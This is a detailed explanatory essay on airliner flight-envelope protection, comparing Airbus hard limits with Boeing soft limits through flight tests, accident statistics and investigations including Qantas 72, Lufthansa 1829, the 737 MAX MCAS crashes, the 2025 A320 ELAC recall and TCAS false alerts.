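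In an emergency pull-up, the aircraft's speed determines whether the limit on angle of attack or the limit on load factor takes effect first. Lift at a given angle of attack grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft flying at *k* times its stalling speed can reach at most *k*² g before the wing stalls. Below about 1.58 times the stalling speed, it cannot reach 2.5 g, so the angle-of-attack limit stops the pull-up. The load-factor limit matters only above that speed.

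These limits are fixed in advance and do not adjust for damage or ice. An iced wing stalls at a lower angle of attack, so an aircraft could stall before the software intervenes. Lombaerts and colleagues designed limits that adapt to the aircraft's current condition, and report that these helped airline crews significantly in difficult simulated approaches and landings.

### When the protections drop away

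After certain combinations of failures, an Airbus changes from normal law to alternate law. According to Lombaerts and colleagues, it loses its limits on angle of attack and bank but keeps the one on load factor. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes the original alternate law as having no pitch protection. The two accounts agree only if Airbus does not count the load factor limit as pitch protection. In direct law, a further step down, the stick moves the control surfaces directly, without envelope protection.

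Airbus has since filled some of these gaps. Aircraft with the newer software also limit the pitch angle in alternate law when the flaps and landing gear are up. A spoken "bank, bank" warns the crew when bank exceeds 45 degrees in alternate or direct law. On updated A320s, losing the yaw-damping function no longer removes the other protections, though they may work less well.

Rogers found no approved or obvious way for a pilot to switch the protections off, but a crew can do it by accident. Two flight augmentation computers help control an A320's rudder, and resetting both at once temporarily removes normal law. Airbus has reworded a checklist that asks crews to reset the computers one after the other, to make it clearer that they must not reset both together.

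AirAsia flight 8501 crashed in December 2014, killing all 162 people on board. Indonesian investigators concluded that the crew had cut the power to both flight augmentation computers in cruise while trying to clear a recurring fault. The autopilot disconnected, the A320 went into alternate law and rolled, and the co-pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

### How a 777 resists its pilot

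The Boeing 777 is also fly-by-wire, but it has soft limits and a full-sized column and wheel. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the wheel resists being turned further. The pilot can bank more steeply by turning it against that force, but the aircraft rolls back to 30 degrees if the pilot lets go.

Near the stall, the column becomes heavier and shakes, and a mark on the display shows how far the nose can rise before the shaking starts. The pilot can't trim away the extra force, as pilots normally do to avoid holding the column. A pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the aircraft. Flying too fast also triggers warnings and a force that the pilot has to overcome to continue.

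The 777 has no fixed limit on pitch angle or load factor. Pulling back further takes more force, but the aircraft Rogers described gave no warning when the load factor passed 2.5 g. A guarded switch on the overhead panel turns off the main flight control computers and gives the pilot direct control.

This difference may have a practical cause as well as a philosophical one. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight research company, which suggested that rising forces work poorly on a control that moves only a short distance. He thinks Airbus may have had to use hard limits once it had chosen a sidestick.

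### The argument over the last g

A pilot who sees a mountain ahead needs to pull up hard at once. In a conventional airliner, pulling too hard can stall the wing or damage the structure, so the pilot has to raise the nose carefully despite having little time. Rogers acknowledges that fear of overstressing the aircraft can delay a recovery. With hard limits, the pilot can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will pitch the aircraft up as hard as the limits allow.

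He objects that this only replaces the pilot's error with the designer's, because the designer has to foresee every situation in which a pilot might need to exceed a limit. He cites the F-16, whose designers had not predicted one kind of deep stall. The flight-control software left pilots too little control to recover from it, so they had to eject until the aircraft received a manual override.

Rogers was mainly concerned with the 2.5 g limit. US rules require an airliner's structure to survive 50 percent more than that, about 3.8 g. Rogers calculated that an A320 could in theory withstand 4.9 g at the end of a flight, because it is lighter after burning fuel. Airbus's head of engineering told him that no structural analysis supported a figure above 3.8 g.

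The extra g would save some height. By the earlier pull-out formula, an airliner in a 30-degree dive at 350 knots loses about 930 feet at 2.5 g and 520 feet at 3.75 g. That 410-foot difference could save everyone on board if the ground is close enough, but only if the aircraft is diving fast and steeply.

In *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999), a magazine column on the dispute, John Lauber of Airbus replied that the purpose of the limits was to keep aircraft out of such dives. He conceded that designers had probably not foreseen everything, but said that loss of control and flying into the ground caused most fatal accidents and that Airbus had designed the limits to prevent these. Airline pilots rarely experience close to 2.5 g, even in training, so he saw little reason to let them fly in conditions they did not know.

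Rogers proposed a button on the sidestick that would allow 3 g when pressed once and 3.5 g when pressed twice. Lauber answered that another half g could take an aircraft from the edge of a stall into a full one, and that no data existed on which to base training. The button could meet the first objection by releasing the limit on load factor but keeping the one on angle of attack, so the extra g would be available only when the aircraft was fast enough to produce it without stalling. The lack of data is a stronger objection, because a pilot would have to decide within seconds that breaking the aircraft was less likely than hitting the ground.

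### Terrain escape in an A330 and a 777

Rogers and other pilots from his committee compared the two designs in flight. They flew a 777-300 at Seattle and an A330-200 at Toulouse, after practising in the manufacturers' simulators. Each run began in a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. At a set altitude, the pilot pulled up as if a ground proximity warning had sounded.

They compared two techniques. The usual one for conventional airliners was to raise the nose smoothly at 3 degrees per second to about 17.5 degrees. The other was to pull the A330's stick fully back, or to pull the 777's column aggressively while watching the mark that showed where the stall warning would begin. The main results were:

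| Aircraft | Pull | Nose-up rate (degrees per second) | Load factor (g) | Height lost (feet) | Time below starting height (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, ready to land, 145 knots | Smooth | 3.2 | 1.38 | 75 | 7.8 |
| | Full back stick | 6.0 | 1.44 | 35 | 5.3 |
| A330, flaps in, 250 knots | Smooth | 3.2 | 1.76 | 68 | 5.7 |
| | Full back stick | 5.5 | 1.83 | 40 | 3.4 |
| 777, ready to land, 150 knots | Smooth | 4.0 | 1.6 | 50 | 5.7 |
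| | Aggressive | 7.6 | 1.7 | 67 | 4.8 |
| 777, flaps in, 300 knots | Smooth | 3.5 | 1.8 | 80 | 4.7 |
| | Aggressive | 6.0 | 2.25 | 60 | 3.1 |

(Rogers also gives 82 and 52 feet for the height lost in the A330's two landing runs.)

Pulling the stick fully back clearly worked better in the A330. When the smoothly flown aircraft had regained its starting height, the one flown with full back stick was 115 feet higher in the landing configuration and 172 feet higher with flaps retracted. Evans writes that 100 feet is the difference between survival and death in most accidents of this kind.

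The 777 did about as well overall, but its pilots had to judge how hard to pull. In the aggressive landing run, the pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees and set off the stall warning. The aircraft gained 900 feet, then stopped climbing at 105 knots with full thrust. A hard limit on angle of attack is meant to prevent this kind of excessive pull-up.

Rogers concluded that soft limits had no distinct advantage in the manoeuvre and that pilots got more consistent results more quickly in the Airbus. The team still preferred soft limits. Rogers called this preference a subjective judgement, based on the premise that pilots might meet a situation the designers had not foreseen. As a compromise, he preferred hard limits with an override.

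The trial is good evidence that the Airbus makes a full-strength pull-up easier, but it hardly tests whether pilots need to exceed 2.5 g, because no run in the table reached that figure. At normal approach speeds, about 1.25 times the stalling speed, the wing can produce only around 1.6 g whatever the software permits. The comparison between aircraft is also uneven because the weights and speeds differed, and there were only a few runs. The pilots who flew the A330 all had experience on the similar A320, while none had a licence rating for the 777.

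The tests had one practical result, a change in procedure at United Airlines. Until then, no US airline with fly-by-wire Airbuses had taught the full-back-stick technique that Airbus recommended, so United's pilots had not been taught to use the main benefit of hard limits in a terrain emergency.

### What four accidents add

Supporters of letting pilots override the limits often cite China Airlines flight 006, the Boeing 747 that dived near San Francisco in 1985. The dive subjected it to about 5 g, twice its design limit. According to Evans, the stress tore off the whole left elevator and three-quarters of the right one, but the crew regained control and landed. The case shows that an airliner can survive loads well above its design limit. A hard limit would have prevented the aircraft from reaching those loads.

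The incident doesn't show that the crew needed 5 g. They recovered at about 9,500 feet over the ocean. In an illustrative 60-degree dive at 400 knots, pulling out at 2.5 g takes about 2,400 feet more than at 5 g, so the crew would still have been about 7,000 feet up. Lauber argued that an Airbus would not have dived at all, because its autopilot would have given up altitude to keep its speed when the engine failed. That is plausible, but he was describing a later aircraft with a different control system.

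In June 1988, an Air France A320 carrying 136 people flew low over an airfield during an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France. It was at about 30 feet, with its engines near idle and its speed falling, when the crew saw trees ahead and applied full power. The engines needed several seconds to respond, and the aircraft sank into the trees, killing three people. The Airbus function that automatically adds thrust when the aircraft gets too slow does not work so close to the ground.

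French investigators blamed the low height, low speed and late application of power, while the captain blamed the aircraft's response. The protection kept the A320 from stalling but could not supply the energy to climb. Habsheim is weak evidence for soft limits, because a pilot free to pull past the limit would have gained little lift before the wing stalled. It is better evidence that pilots should not trust the protections to make a dangerous manoeuvre safe.

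US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese in January 2009, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The NTSB noted that the A320's flight-envelope protections let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. But they also reduced his nose-up command in the final moments, so the aircraft did not reach the maximum angle of attack that normal law allows. It hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, whereas certification for ditching had assumed 3.5.

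The NTSB attributed the hard touchdown partly to the captain's difficulty in maintaining his intended speed. Slightly more nose-up response might have softened the impact, but a pilot flying by feel so close to the stall could easily have done worse. The case therefore supports refining the protection more than removing it.

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after ice crystals blocked the A330's airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law, which removed the limit on angle of attack. One co-pilot pulled the nose up and kept pulling back on his sidestick while the stall warning sounded. The aircraft stalled and fell for more than three minutes, and all 228 people on board died.

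In normal law, the same inputs would not have stalled the aircraft. Pulling fully back is a correct way to escape terrain while the protection works, but it can be fatal once the protection is lost, so a crew that depends on a hard limit has to know immediately when the limit is gone. Rogers' override button would need an equally clear indication that the protection is off.

Airbus's later changes deal with much of this sequence. Its older autopilots needed at least two reliable sources of airspeed. Updated autopilots can also use an airspeed estimate based mainly on angle of attack, weight and load factor, so they stay engaged even if all three normal sources fail.

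### Whether accident rates show that it works

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth, from 1988, adds fly-by-wire and envelope protection. Over each generation's whole history, the fourth's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 percent lower than the third's, and its rate of aircraft destroyed or written off in such accidents is 89 percent lower. Airbus attributes much of the difference to envelope protection.

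The comparison favours newer aircraft because they have made more of their flights recently, and training, regulation and weather forecasting improved after the 1980s. Airbus itself attributes a notable part of the general improvement in safety to training, regulation and safety culture.

Comparing the same years removes most of this problem. From 2016 to 2025, third-generation aircraft had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, and fourth-generation aircraft had none. Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so 100 million for the decade is a cautious guess. At the third generation's rate, that many flights would have produced about six accidents, and the probability of having none by chance would be about 1 in 400.

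Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but newer aircraft may also have better operators and equipment. The fatal accident rate for all causes was 0.14 per million flights for the third generation and 0.04 for the fourth. Loss of control accounts for 0.06 of that 0.10 gap, so something else must explain the rest. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation aircraft, and envelope protection would probably not have prevented any of them. One was the collision over the Potomac. In the other two, a cargo aircraft left the runway and hit a ground vehicle, and another lost an engine on take-off. The two cargo aircraft were 32 and 34 years old.

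Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, offer a rough check. Envelope protection should do little to prevent them, yet the rate of fatal excursions fell by 60 percent between the same two generations. If better operators and other improvements had also cut loss-of-control accidents by 60 percent, 40 out of every 100 would have remained, but only 9 did. By this estimate, the protections and anything else specific to loss of control removed about three-quarters of those 40. The estimate is crude because fourth-generation aircraft also have some technology that helps prevent runway excursions.

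A comparison of two competing aircraft is less encouraging. The 737-600 to -900 series has conventional controls but is similar in size and use to the A320 family. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the following rates per million departures:

| Aircraft | Destroyed or written off, with deaths on board | All destroyed or written off |
|---|---|---|
| A320 family, before the neo | 0.07 | 0.17 |
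| 737-600 to -900 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The comparison shows no effect from envelope protection, but it could easily miss one. The A320 entered service almost ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous, and the rates include accidents of every kind. Loss of control caused 32 percent of fatal jet accidents from 2005 to 2025, so preventing all loss-of-control accidents would lower the total by only about a third. With 14 fatal losses for the A320 and 11 for the 737, chance could obscure even a difference of that size.

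Classification also affects the result, because Airbus doesn't count an accident as loss of control if a system failure was its main cause. A crash in which envelope protection acted on faulty data could therefore fall into another category, so the loss-of-control rate mostly measures the protection's benefits and leaves out its harms. The ten-year record of no fatal accidents also begins just over a year after AirAsia 8501. It excludes the Boeing 787 that crashed after take-off in June 2025 because investigators had not yet established the cause.

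These figures can't show whether hard or soft limits work better. The fourth generation includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, but Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of its flights in 2025. If other manufacturers' aircraft made 21 million of the decade's assumed 100 million flights, they would have had only about 1.3 fatal loss-of-control accidents at the third generation's rate. Even at that rate, there would be more than a one-in-four chance of having none, so the record of soft limits is too short to show whether they work as well as hard limits.

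### What regulators required

Airworthiness rules were written for airliners that pilots could stall, so the authorities could not apply them unchanged to the A320. For unusual features, the FAA writes special conditions that a design must meet in addition to the ordinary rules. Its conditions for hard-limited aircraft require the protection to prevent a stall when the pilot manoeuvres and to cope with gusts and wind shear.

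They also require that the pilot be able to reach at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted and 2 g with them extended, and bank to at least 65 degrees. The A330's limits are therefore almost as tight as the FAA would accept. The FAA did not require an override, which means it judged this much manoeuvring enough for an emergency.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of American government and industry, also accepted both designs. In the *Implementation Plan for Flight Envelope Protection in New Airplane Designs* (2003), its Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team considered envelope protection the most effective way to prevent future loss-of-control accidents. The team wanted new designs to protect against excessive bank, low speed and high angle of attack, and to compensate for uneven engine thrust, "using hard or soft limits".

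It sought this by letter rather than regulation. The manufacturers' trade association wrote to Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier, and SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022) records that all four agreed to include envelope protection in future aircraft. The team's list did not include a limit on load factor, the limit that Rogers most wanted pilots to be able to exceed.

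## Investigations of automation that was wrong

A protection that restrains the pilot depends on its sensors, and accident rates reveal little about what happens when those sensors are wrong. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) counts only about one significant upset every two years in its fleet, which leaves few events for statistical analysis. Investigators can, however, follow the recorded data from a single flight second by second.

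### Qantas 72: spikes from one unit

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers. One of the three separate units that supplied its flight-control computers with speed, altitude and angle of attack began sending false values in short spikes. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's accident investigator, describes how, two minutes later, the computers responded to false spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down.

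The other two units were working correctly, and the computers had a filter for this kind of fault. When one value jumped away from the rest, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, long enough for a single spike to end. *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, quotes the investigators as saying that the filter could not manage several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. A second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended got through, and the computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

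The command lasted less than two seconds. The flight recorder shows a peak vertical acceleration of −0.80 g. At that acceleration, an unbelted passenger with a metre of headroom hits the ceiling in about half a second. The dive injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond until the false command ended. A second, milder dive came almost three minutes after the first. The crew could not know whether there would be a third, so they declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

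Airbus redesigned the filter. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, the dive was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. If that was the true rate, another 28 million hours of testing would still have had a 37 percent chance of missing the fault. Investigators never found out why the unit failed. The ATSB identified two other flights on which a unit failed in a similar way without upsetting the aircraft, so a dive also required the computers to accept the bad data, a flaw Airbus could fix.

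### Lufthansa 1829: when the majority is wrong

Comparing three sensors works if at most one is faulty. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 passengers took off from Bilbao for Munich in rain. According to the recorded values in Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the first angle-of-attack sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after take-off, and the second stuck at 4.6 degrees a minute later.

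Those are ordinary angles for a climb. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the computers lower their threshold as it climbs and accelerates. By the top of the climb, the threshold was 0.3 degrees below the recorded values, according to SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down.

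Normal sidestick inputs could not stop the descent, and the aircraft lost 4,000 feet. After about a minute the computers rejected the third sensor, the only correct one, because it disagreed with the other two. This nevertheless allowed the captain to fly level, as long as he kept the stick two-thirds of the way back.

The crew asked their airline's technical staff for help by text message. The staff suggested switching off two of the three air data units, then wrote at 08:57 that switching off one might be enough, according to replies quoted in the interim report of Germany's BFU. Two minutes later the crew switched off the second unit. The flight controls changed to alternate law, which has no limit on angle of attack, and the crew no longer had to hold the stick back. This was nearly an hour after the dive, and the flight continued to Munich.

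The crew had in effect disabled the protection by cutting off its data. Rogers had found no approved way to switch the protections off. European regulators provided one in their first response to this flight, an emergency directive in which they explained how to recognise blocked sensors and instructed crews to switch off two of the air data units. In a later directive, they required software that was better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

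The aircraft had enough height to recover partly because of the angle at which its sensors stuck. Sensors stuck at about 4 degrees become dangerous only when an aircraft is flying fast for its altitude, which usually happens far from the ground. Sensors stuck at a larger angle could have triggered the protection at a lower altitude.

### How MCAS acquired its power

Munro (2022) saw similarities between the Lufthansa incident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in *Airbus AoA*, a post on a security company's blog. In both cases, false angle-of-attack data made software push the nose down. But the MAX had conventional controls and no Airbus-style envelope protection, and its software used one sensor at a time.

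The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, their housings produce extra lift, which tends to raise the nose and makes the control column easier to pull. Certification rules do not allow the column to become easier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

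Boeing first intended MCAS for steep turns at high speed. It required both a high angle of attack and a high load factor, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, flight tests showed a similar problem at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the load-factor condition, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without a high load factor. Without that condition, a single faulty sensor could activate the system.

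MCAS as Boeing first delivered it worked as follows:

1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, a flight-control computer read the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS did not compare them.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, for up to about nine seconds.
3. The pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. Pulling the column back, which stops automatic trim on older 737s, did not stop MCAS.
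4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could start again if the reading was still high. Boeing set no limit on the number of repetitions.

Because MCAS could activate repeatedly, the 2.5-degree limit on each activation barely limited the stabiliser's total movement. If MCAS added 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reversed 1.5, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees further nose-down after four rounds, close to the end of its travel.

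### Three crews

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their final report a year later that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times and then gave control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

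A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used two cutout switches on the centre console to turn off the electric trim, then flew to their destination. Their written report did not mention the switches.

The FAA first responded in November 2018 by reminding pilots of the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which uses those switches. In an analysis the next month, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

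On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees. Ethiopian investigators later blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had struck the sensor. MCAS activated, and the crew did use the cutout switches. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and as the aircraft accelerated, the force of the air made the hand wheel for the stabiliser too heavy to turn. The recorded data indicate that the crew then switched the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

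Three crews had faced a false MCAS activation, and only one had kept control. Three cases are too few to estimate how often crews would keep control, but enough to rule out a very high success rate. If 99 crews in 100 could cope, the chance of losing at least two of the first three aircraft would be about 1 in 3,400.

### What Boeing assumed and what pilots knew

Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. With that rating, Boeing could justify using one sensor. The rating depended on Boeing's expectation that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

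The final report of a US House of Representatives committee, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Boeing had used a simulator to test pilots' responses to an unwanted activation, and the NTSB examined those tests after the crashes. In its September 2019 recommendations, the board pointed out that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop but did not have to deal with a shaking column, conflicting speed readings and several other alerts at the same time.

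Airline pilots also had less information than the test pilots. The flight crew manual did not explain MCAS, and many pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had a commercial reason to minimize the system's importance, because it had promised airlines that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA staff who set the training requirements did not know that MCAS now worked at low speed. Boeing had also meant all the aircraft to have an alert that warned when the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only on those with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later software update, but airlines found out only after the first crash.

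Billings's complaint about opaque automation fits this case better than it fits any of the accidents he could draw on. Pilots kept their formal authority, including the means to switch off the stabiliser's motor, but they had to work out within seconds that they needed to do so, while several alerts pointed to other problems.

### The evidence behind MCAS and Auto GCAS

Like MCAS, Auto GCAS moves the controls without asking, and a false activation near the ground could kill the pilot. Its designers prepared for that possibility much more thoroughly:

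| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After an alert pilot would normally have pulled up | Whenever one sensor reads too high, with flaps up and autopilot off |
| Evidence about unwanted action | Pilots' measured comfort limits, then low flying to look for nuisances | Simulator trials without the accompanying alerts |
| If the data are bad | Monitoring software blocks the recovery | MCAS acts on them |
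| What pilots knew | Cockpit symbols showed it was about to act | Most did not know it existed |
| How a pilot stops it | A switch on the stick cancels the recovery | Trim switches interrupt it; cutout switches disable electric trim |
| Afterwards | It returns control | It repeats while the reading stays high |

Boeing flight-tested MCAS, and the system worked as designed when its data were right, but the evidence about wrong activations was incomplete. Boeing assumed that pilots would always correct an unneeded manoeuvre, which in effect set the harm from one, *c* in the earlier inequality, close to zero.

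MCAS also offered little benefit to weigh against its risks. Auto GCAS prevents fighter crashes that were killing pilots every year, whereas MCAS made the control column feel right in manoeuvres that airline pilots hardly ever fly, so it could save few lives even when it worked perfectly. It therefore needed very strong evidence that it would do no harm, but it had less than Auto GCAS did.

### Why MCAS was not a hard limit

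MCAS, the system involved in the 737 MAX crashes, worked differently from the hard limits in the dispute between Airbus and Boeing over computers overruling pilots. An Airbus hard limit stops the pilot's own command at a fixed boundary. MCAS had no such boundary, and it moved a different control surface from the one the pilot was pulling with. Pilots could counter it every time if they knew to use the trim switches and trimmed for long enough.

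Unlike the Airbus design, MCAS formally left final authority with the pilot. In practice, that authority was of little use because MCAS could undo an override five seconds later, and the Lion Air captain had to override it more than 20 times.

For a time, the Qantas A330 and the Lufthansa A321 did not respond to the stick at all, but their computers stayed within limits on load and pitch even while acting on false data. The A330's dive was violent and brief, and the A321's was long but shallow enough to recover from. MCAS had no such limit on the total effect of its actions.

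### The redesign and the law of 2020

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the column alone. Boeing made the disagreement alert work on every MAX, and the FAA required simulator training.

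Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is right, so the new MCAS shuts off when they do. This is acceptable because the aircraft can still be flown without MCAS. European regulators also got Boeing to commit to developing a third source of angle-of-attack data. With three sources, a system can reject the one that disagrees with the other two, but on the Lufthansa flight the rejected source was the correct one.

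Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Two of its provisions closely correspond to what went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA how a system works and how it can fail if, without a command from the crew, it operates a function needed to control the aircraft. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature to the manufacturer.

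The Act still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior management and its other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. That August the FAA issued a rule tightening how manufacturers analyse combinations of failures, including failures that stay hidden until something else breaks. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years, so in 2026 the company's employees still do some of the certification work on the agency's behalf.

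Congress also softened the Act's ban on certifying new airliners after December 2022 without a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Just before the deadline, it exempted the remaining MAX versions and in return required Boeing to fit improvements to the whole MAX fleet, including the additional angle-of-attack source and a way to silence a false stall warning. This is a sensible trade because a false stall warning had distracted both crews that crashed, but the MAX still has an older way of presenting several alerts at once.

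### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The autopilot had stayed engaged throughout. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to a copy of the American investigators' record on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

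The aircraft has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). JetBlue told the FAA that the second one was the cause, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Airbus then found a weakness in one combination of hardware and software. Its 28 November alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), warned that solar flares could affect a type of ELAC running software standard L104. In the worst case, the elevator might move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software standards on the same hardware were not vulnerable.

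A software update can make an aircraft worse at coping with the effects of radiation. High-energy particles sometimes flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that avionics designers expect this, so they have several channels do the same calculation and outvote the wrong one, or have the software keep three copies of each critical value. Daniels, who has developed such software, guesses that the L104 update added functions that the other channel did not cross-check.

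*Single event upset*, from the Belgian solar-physics centre SIDC, cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours, and the thousands of airliners in the air would together have many every hour. Almost all of these errors must be harmless. However, the storm came after the JetBlue flight, so the estimate is not evidence of conditions on 30 October.

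Radiation therefore remains a suspected cause. According to the BEA's preliminary note, the dive probably happened while one ELAC was handing over to the other. Both explanations may be right if corrupted data caused the handover. The NTSB's investigation is still open, and its text, in a copy stored in August 2026, calls the software design only a possible contributing factor.

Without waiting for proof, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA issued emergency directives on the day of Airbus's alert, requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes this as a temporary grounding of half the world's A320-family fleet. For most aircraft the work meant reloading the previous software, L103+, and Airbus allowed three hours of labour for it. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320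 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 1,000 older aircraft would need new hardware. Within days, fewer than 100 of some 6,000 aircraft still needed the work, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

The JetBlue upset killed no one and led to a grounding after 29 days. The MAX flew for 135 days after the Lion Air crash and was grounded only after a second crash. Airbus, unlike Boeing, had an older version that was known to work, but the comparison still fairly shows how much each regulator was willing to rely on pilots' ability to cope.

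EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft, accepts other computers besides those with L103+, and still describes the malfunction as a possible contributing factor.

L104 was meant to add protection, so the episode is evidence against the view that more protection is always safer. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) identifies L104 as the software that gave the A320 its pitch limit in alternate law and kept other protections working after more kinds of failure. Airlines that went back to L103+ gave up these functions, which address accidents like Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501. In February 2026 Airbus listed only 20 percent of A320-family aircraft as having the pitch limit.

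### Advisories about aircraft that are not there

TCAS takes most of its data from other aircraft by radio, so errors can come from outside the aircraft. On 1 March 2025, a month after the collision over the Potomac, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received TCAS alerts when no aircraft was near enough to explain them. Some crews abandoned their approaches. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone equipment nearby in the radio band TCAS uses, although the FAA had warned the Navy about interference.

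That happened by accident during testing, but someone could also do it deliberately by spoofing, which means transmitting false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. According to the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners*, researchers used spoofing to trigger false collision alerts in certified equipment and to disable a critical function of TCAS. In January 2025 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a notice titled *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, which covers version 7.1 and all earlier versions.

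OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, reports in *DC False Alerts* that an attack to suppress resolution advisories (RAs) would take great expertise and that there is no sign anyone has tried it. Newer transponders or ACAS X would prevent it. The weakness exists because TCAS, by an old design choice, relies on cooperation between aircraft and has little means of checking who is transmitting.

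ICAO's exception for the safety of the aircraft does not cover a pilot who merely suspects that an RA is false. This limit makes sense because pilots can often assess dangers such as terrain or a stall, but usually cannot tell whether an RA is false. In cloud, a phantom and a real aircraft look the same on the display.

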